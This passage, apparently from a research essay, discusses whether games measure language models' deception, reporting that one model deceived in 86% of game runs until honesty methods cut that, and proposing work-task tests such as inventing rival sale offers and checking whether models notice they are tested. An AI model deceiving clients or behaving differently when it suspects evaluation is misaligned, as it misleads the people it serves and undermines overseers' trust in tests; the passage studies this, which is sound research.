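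These correlations cover only ten models from three developers, so the lower one is barely significant even if we treat the models as independent. They may also reflect ability rather than discretion, because secret-keeping correlated even more strongly (0.85 and 0.91) with a test of whether models can track who knows what.

Casey and colleagues tested whether methods that make models more honest in other settings also reduce deception in the game. They applied two such methods, which research teams overlapping with their own had developed, to Qwen3.6-27B. The unmodified model deceived in 86% of runs. Shifting its internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty reduced this to zero at the strongest setting, and training it to give honest answers reduced it to 6%. Play in the game and honesty elsewhere therefore seem to share some causes, at least in this model. But this doesn't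 show that models that deceive more in the game also deceive more elsewhere. Both methods might simply make a model more inclined to say everything it knows.

### A study of prediction

A direct test would pair each game with a work task that has similar incentives but doesn't look like a game. For a poker bluff, the task could be selling a used machine for a client, with the agent free to invent a rival offer. For the trust game, the agent could decide how much to pay a new supplier in advance. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios involving several agents, could supply ideas for more tasks.

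Each task would need a second version in which lying brings no benefit, such as a sale at a price the buyer has already accepted. If an agent invented rival offers equally often in both versions, carelessness would be a better explanation than strategy. Agents should have the tools and files they would have at work, and the files should contain the facts a program needs to check the agents' claims. Agents should have no way to reach real people or outside systems.

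The researchers could randomly vary how realistic the tasks look, and ask each model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. The answers might be unreliable, but the random variation would still be informative. If game scores predicted conduct only in obviously artificial tasks, they would be of little use to a company.

The main analysis would use one set of models to fit a formula that predicts conduct in the work tasks from game scores, publish the formula, and then use it to forecast the conduct of about 30 models released later. These forecasts should also have to be more accurate than ones that are easier to produce, based on a general capability score or on the model's own account of what it would do.

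A small sample of the actual work tasks would be the strongest alternative to games for predicting a model's conduct at work. If a model's conduct in ten sales predicted its conduct in the next hundred better than 3,000 hands of poker did, a company would have little reason to use poker.
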